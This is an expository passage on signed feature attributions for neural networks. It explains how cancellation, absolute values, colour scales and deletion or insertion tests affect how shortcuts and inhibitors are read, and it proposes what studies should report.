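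A user who doesn't suspect a tag may choose images without one to explain. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model on images without the tag, and concluded that these heatmaps don't reveal the problem. For integrated gradients, the heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, but a user with a single model has no normal model to compare it with and no tag in the image to notice.

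Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The SmoothGrad rating was the same whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell below 3 only for participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV, which tests named concepts instead of pixels.

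*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective when the shortcut is unknown. But a difference between two models' explanations doesn't by itself identify the feature responsible.

Comparing models can help more when the tester already suspects a particular shortcut. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use three models to test whether, for example, a chest X-ray classifier relies on signs of the patient's sex. The first is the model under test, the second is a balanced model trained on data where sex and disease are unrelated, and the third predicts sex. For each model, they rank image regions by their attributions and combine the rankings over the test set. If the model under test ranks regions more like the sex predictor than the balanced model does, it may be using the shortcut.

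All three models are tested on the same images, so a bright or sharp-edged region can't by itself explain a difference between the models. The measures also changed with how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in training. But the evidence is a correlation between heatmaps, and the method requires labels for the suspected attribute. Achara and colleagues designed the method for features that people can't see, so it doesn't require knowing where the shortcut is.

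### From a suspicious score to a test

Suppose a user computes attributions for a network's "disease" output, and a hospital tag gets a score. The sign suggests whether the tag raised or lowered the output, but the score has several possible explanations.

| Score of the tag | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The tag raised the output for "disease" relative to the baseline | The tag is new to the model, or the model is removing its effect from other pixels |
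| Negative | The tag lowered the output | The tag is a shortcut for "healthy", or it covers something that the model relies on |
| Zero | The method found no net effect on this image | The tag matches the baseline, its effects cancel, or the model treats a missing tag as evidence |

A positive score is therefore a reason to test the tag, but a negative or zero score does not rule it out. Finding out whether tags are associated with the disease requires counting them among healthy and ill patients, because the score does not show this.

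The quickest test is to add the tag to images without one and remove it from images that have one, changing nothing else. The test should include images from both classes and a control patch of similar size and brightness. If the tag moves the output towards "disease" much more than the control patch does, the model responds to the tag itself.

The edit should imitate how the feature arises in real data. In the suppressor example, changing x₂ but not the noise in x₁ could make the network appear to rely on a shortcut. A translucent watermark likewise changes the pixels underneath it, and a network that has learned to subtract the watermark should give nearly the same output with and without it.

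Editing still doesn't show where the response came from. In the cat and dog experiment, the networks that had never seen a watermark did worst, with an AUROC of 0.85, on test images where most dogs and few cats had one. This suggests that the watermark pushed their outputs towards "cat", although they couldn't have learned that from the training data.

Retraining answers this question. The user trains one set of models on the original data and another on data where the tag is equally common in both classes, using several random seeds for each, and repeats the edits on both sets of models. If the tag's effect largely disappears in the balanced models, the association in the original data was responsible. Testing both sets of models on new images where the tag is unrelated to the disease shows how much the shortcut harms performance, as it did in the watermark study.

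Whether an association is spurious depends on where the model will be used. Clark and colleagues give the example of a gene that causes both the symptoms of a disease and visible changes in a brain scan. The changes don't cause the disease, but a model can safely use them for diagnosis as long as the gene has the same effects in new patients.

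## Summing, displaying and benchmarking signed attributions

Users rarely see raw scores. Software has usually summed each pixel's colour channels, smoothed neighbouring pixels or averaged over many inputs before it displays a heatmap or table, and it has often taken absolute values too. The order of these steps can change the result, because opposite signs cancel in a sum unless the software takes absolute values first.

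### Colour channels

A colour pixel has three inputs and therefore three scores.

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Signed sum | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 3 | 3 |

The signed sums preserve completeness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots their absolute values, so pixels B and C look the same even though B lowered the output and C raised it. Taking absolute values before summing also hides this difference, and it makes A the brightest pixel.

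Whether pixel A should be bright depends on whether the map is meant to show the effect of the whole pixel or of its separate colour channels. In a linear model, setting all of A to its baseline leaves the output unchanged, so its score as a whole should be zero. But the model does respond to A's colour, since removing only the red would lower the output by 4.

Other kinds of input need the same step. A language model represents each token by a long list of numbers that mean little individually. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the scores of these numbers into one signed score per token, then adds token scores into totals for names, sentences or passages. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for networks that process graphs, where a node, such as an atom in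 a molecule, can have several features. Both keep the signs, so the totals remain complete.

The colour scale can still hide the sign. If software rescales scores from between −7 and +9 to between 0 and 1, the strongest inhibitor becomes 0 and a feature with no effect becomes 0.44. On a scale from black to white, the inhibitor looks irrelevant and the irrelevant feature looks moderately important. A scale with a neutral colour at zero and equal ranges on both sides avoids this. Many displays also cap extreme scores so a few pixels don't dominate the picture, and the caption should give the cap.

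### Neighbouring pixels and tokens

Suppose four neighbouring pixels score +6, −6, +6 and −6. Averaging each pair gives 0, while averaging the absolute values gives 6. Reporting the region's positive total (+12) and negative total (−12) separately shows that the region contains opposing scores.

Sums and means can also rank regions differently. A region of 100 pixels that each score +0.1 has a sum of +10 and a mean of +0.1, while a region of five pixels that each score +1 has a sum of +5 and a mean of +1. The sum is the region's share of the output, and the mean measures how concentrated that share is. The same applies to long and short sentences.

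### Averaging over a data set

The table summarises the scores of three features over many inputs.

| Feature's scores | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 on half the inputs, −5 on the rest | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| +5 on every input | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +50 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The mean makes the first feature look irrelevant. The mean absolute value shows that it matters but doesn't distinguish it from the second feature. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared score) is the same for all three, because squaring gives rare large scores extra weight.

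Two of these numbers together say much more than one. The mean and the mean absolute value give the average positive and negative contributions:

average positive part = (mean absolute value + mean) / 2

average negative part = (mean absolute value − mean) / 2

For the first feature, both are 2.5. For the second, they are 5 and 0.

Researchers at Apollo Research faced this choice in 2024, when they wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact so that they could divide a network into modules. They used integrated gradients and needed to combine the scores from many inputs into one number. They first tried to attribute a measure of the later feature's overall size across the data set, but found counterexamples, including cases where positive and negative attributions cancelled. They settled on the root mean square of the scores on individual inputs.

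This choice gives up both the direction of the interaction and completeness. If two features score +5 and −5 on every input, their contributions add up to 0, but their root mean squares add up to 10. The Apollo researchers accepted this because they needed only the strength of each interaction. They also wanted to keep interactions that make a large difference on only a few inputs, and giving large scores extra weight helps do that. They knew of no case where the measure was zero for a feature that obviously mattered, provided they described the activations in suitable coordinates.

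Splitting the data into groups can prevent cancellation without discarding the sign. *TRACE* (2026) explains the difference between a model's "yes" and "no" logits on questions about sounds. A sound that supports the right answer should score positive when that answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no", so pooling all the questions could hide its effect. The paper lists the positive, negative and net attribution separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no", and for questions the model got right or wrong. When the correct answer was "no", only questions about the order of sounds had the expected negative net attribution. Absolute values would have concealed the failure on the other types of question.

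### Recalibrating scores that swing between signs

The scores in image heatmaps often alternate between positive and negative, even across a nearly uniform patch. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Re-Calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* that users take absolute values because the signed maps look implausible. They object that this changes the ranking of the pixels and discards the properties, such as completeness, that justified the method.

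They blame the swings on the points where the methods measure gradients. In their view, a pixel's reference should be a nearby value that lowers the output for the class. Common baselines, such as random noise or training images, often lie in the wrong direction or too far away, so gradients measured on the way to them can have the wrong sign.

Recalibration checks each point separately for each pixel. If x̃ is a point between the baseline and the input, it keeps the point for pixel i only if

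(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ > 0

with the gradient measured at x̃. It then averages the products that remain and multiplies by a constant. A cheaper version applies the same test to the score from each whole baseline. The table shows this version with four baselines, leaving out the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Pixel | Scores from four baselines | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Recalibrated |
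|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | +6, −4, +2, −5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weak supporter | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inhibitor | −5, −5, −5, −5 | −5 | 5 | Nothing left to average |

Recalibration averages only positive terms, so its scores can't be negative, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to use the actual scores instead of their absolute values. The method defines a pixel's absence as whatever lowers the output, which assumes that every pixel supports the class. It therefore removes any real inhibition along with the swings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may violate completeness. It must do so whenever the output is lower than at the baseline, because nonnegative scores can't add up to a negative number.

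They tested recalibration on five methods that use several baselines. Their main pixel-perturbation test compared the model's output on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels with its output on images that kept only the lowest-ranked, where a larger difference means a better ranking. On ImageNet, recalibrated scores did best for all five methods, and the original methods' results depended heavily on taking absolute values. In one VGG-16 example, on a measure where lower is better, recalibrated scores got 3.7 to 10.8, absolute values 4.3 to 11.3 and signed scores 13.0 to 33.1. Taking absolute values alone therefore gave most of the improvement over signed scores.

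The poor result for signed scores is evidence that the signs are wrong. Correctly identified inhibitors would rank lowest, and an image made only of them should produce a very low output, which would increase the difference. But the test doesn't show that each negative score was wrong, because positive and negative pixels are often mixed together on the same object, and the negative pixels may have left enough of it to recognise.

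### Later work on absolute values

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, compared signed and absolute scores directly. The team trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever a picture contained a hidden trigger, such as a watermark. They then computed attributions for that class and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean picture. A good method should score the trigger's pixels highest, so that replacing them stops the false prediction.

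Absolute values helped methods based on plain gradients on all three data sets. This makes sense, because a gradient's sign doesn't show whether the pixel's present value raised the output. Grad-CAM did about equally well with or without absolute values, even when its final ReLU was removed. Methods based on integrated gradients depended less on absolute values when the images were darker, perhaps because dark images are closer to the black baseline. Recalibration improved these methods again, though by less on darker images.

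The benchmark can't show whether discarding negative scores is safe. The trigger always raises the output for the chosen class, so the correct attributions contain no negative scores.

Newer methods can avoid negative scores by design. One of them, IDGI, follows a path from the baseline to the input and divides each change in the output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. In the linear spam filter from the first section, the gradients are 3 for the links and −7 for the known sender, so their squares are 9 and 49. The output rises by 2, so the links get +0.31 and the sender gets +1.69. These scores are complete, but the sender has the larger positive score even though it lowered the output.

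Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also use squared gradients but spread the credit more evenly when the gradients are small. Their weights are never negative either, so a score is negative only if the output fell along part of the path. Compared with the next-best method, their method was about 24% better at locating objects, and its scores changed much less when the input was slightly altered. Its average lead on deletion and insertion tests was only 0.44%. These results support using the method to find sensitive areas, but not reading its signs as evidence for or against a class.

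### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and reruns the model after each step. A low average output counts as success. An insertion test starts with all the features removed and restores them in the same order, so a high average counts as success.

Researchers use two different rankings. Ranking by signed score asks which features hold the output up. Ranking by absolute value asks which features move the output most in either direction. Consider the model

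f = 10 + 6A + 3B − 7C

where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. The correct scores are +6, +3 and −7.

| Order of removal | All present | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Absolute: C, A, B | 12 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 13.5 |

With the absolute order, removing C first raises the output, and the test counts this as a failure. If a method wrongly scored C as zero, C would be removed last and the average would improve to 7.75. The insertion test has the same problem, since restoring the features by absolute value gives an average of 8.5, compared with 14.25 for the signed order.

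*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that process images and text, uses the absolute order. It also replaces each output on the deletion curve with the lowest output so far. In the example, the curve would be 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the rise to 19 would disappear. C would still delay the fall, but the curve would not show that C had lowered the output.

The signed order doesn't penalise C, but it can't confirm C's score, because any negative score or zero would produce the same order. Myana and colleagues note that these tests depend only on the ranking, so they can't detect scores of the wrong size. Removing C alone is more informative, because the output should rise by 7. With many features, the user can remove the most negative ones first and check whether the output rises.

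Published tests often leave out this step. Feng and colleagues stress that negative scores identify opposing evidence, but their tests remove or keep only the nodes with the highest signed scores. Liang and colleagues use the signed order for one of their deletion scores and only the positive scores for the other. On the language model Qwen3-8B, they got the lowest result with the signed order on 10 of 13 tasks. The six competing methods differed in more than their treatment of sign, so this doesn't show that the signs caused the improvement.

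### Why finding the object doesn't validate negative scores

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a human annotation. One common version, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. Another measures how much the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the object's outline. Replacing every negative score with zero normally changes neither result, so a method can pass even if all its negative scores are wrong.

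The tests of Relative Attributing Propagation made this problem worse by counting negative scores inside the bounding box as errors, even though parts of the object itself can be evidence against the class.

Even positive scores can pass a localisation test without showing what the model relied on. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model may rely on something outside the bounding box while the heatmap highlights what a person would expect. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with handwritten digits, where the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicates the class. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch, but an edge detector highlighted the digit and would have scored higher on a localisation test.

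Objects also tend to be near the middle of a photograph. When the same article's ablation test removed a box around each heatmap's centre of mass, real heatmaps did only slightly better than random noise.

Validating negative scores requires either a network with known inhibitors, such as the hand-built motion network of Hesse and colleagues, or a removal test that checks whether the output rises.

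### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, how the method represents absent features, and the path or sampling plan. It also includes the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation error, a check with randomised weights or labels, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Under the definition of a feature, authors should state whether they took absolute values or clipped, smoothed or combined the scores. This is easy to forget, and in their own example for an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey state only that the scores are for individual pixels.

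The checklist doesn't ask for net and gross totals, which readers need in order to see cancellation. A short report on the clipped spam filter could include them like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Explained output | The filter's score after clipping, which is 2 for this message |
| Baseline | A message with no links from an unknown sender, which scores 0 |
| Rule | Exact Shapley values, averaged over both orders |
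| Scores | Links +5.5, known sender −3.5 |
| Treatment of negatives | Kept, with no absolute values, clipping or rescaling of the scores |
| Totals | Net 2, gross 9 |
| Checks | The scores add up to 2, and the four-run test gives 2, 9, 0 and 0, so the known sender acts as a veto |

A summary of many inputs should also give the number of inputs and each feature's average positive and negative parts. Authors who combine pixels or tokens into regions should say whether they took absolute values before or after summing the scores.
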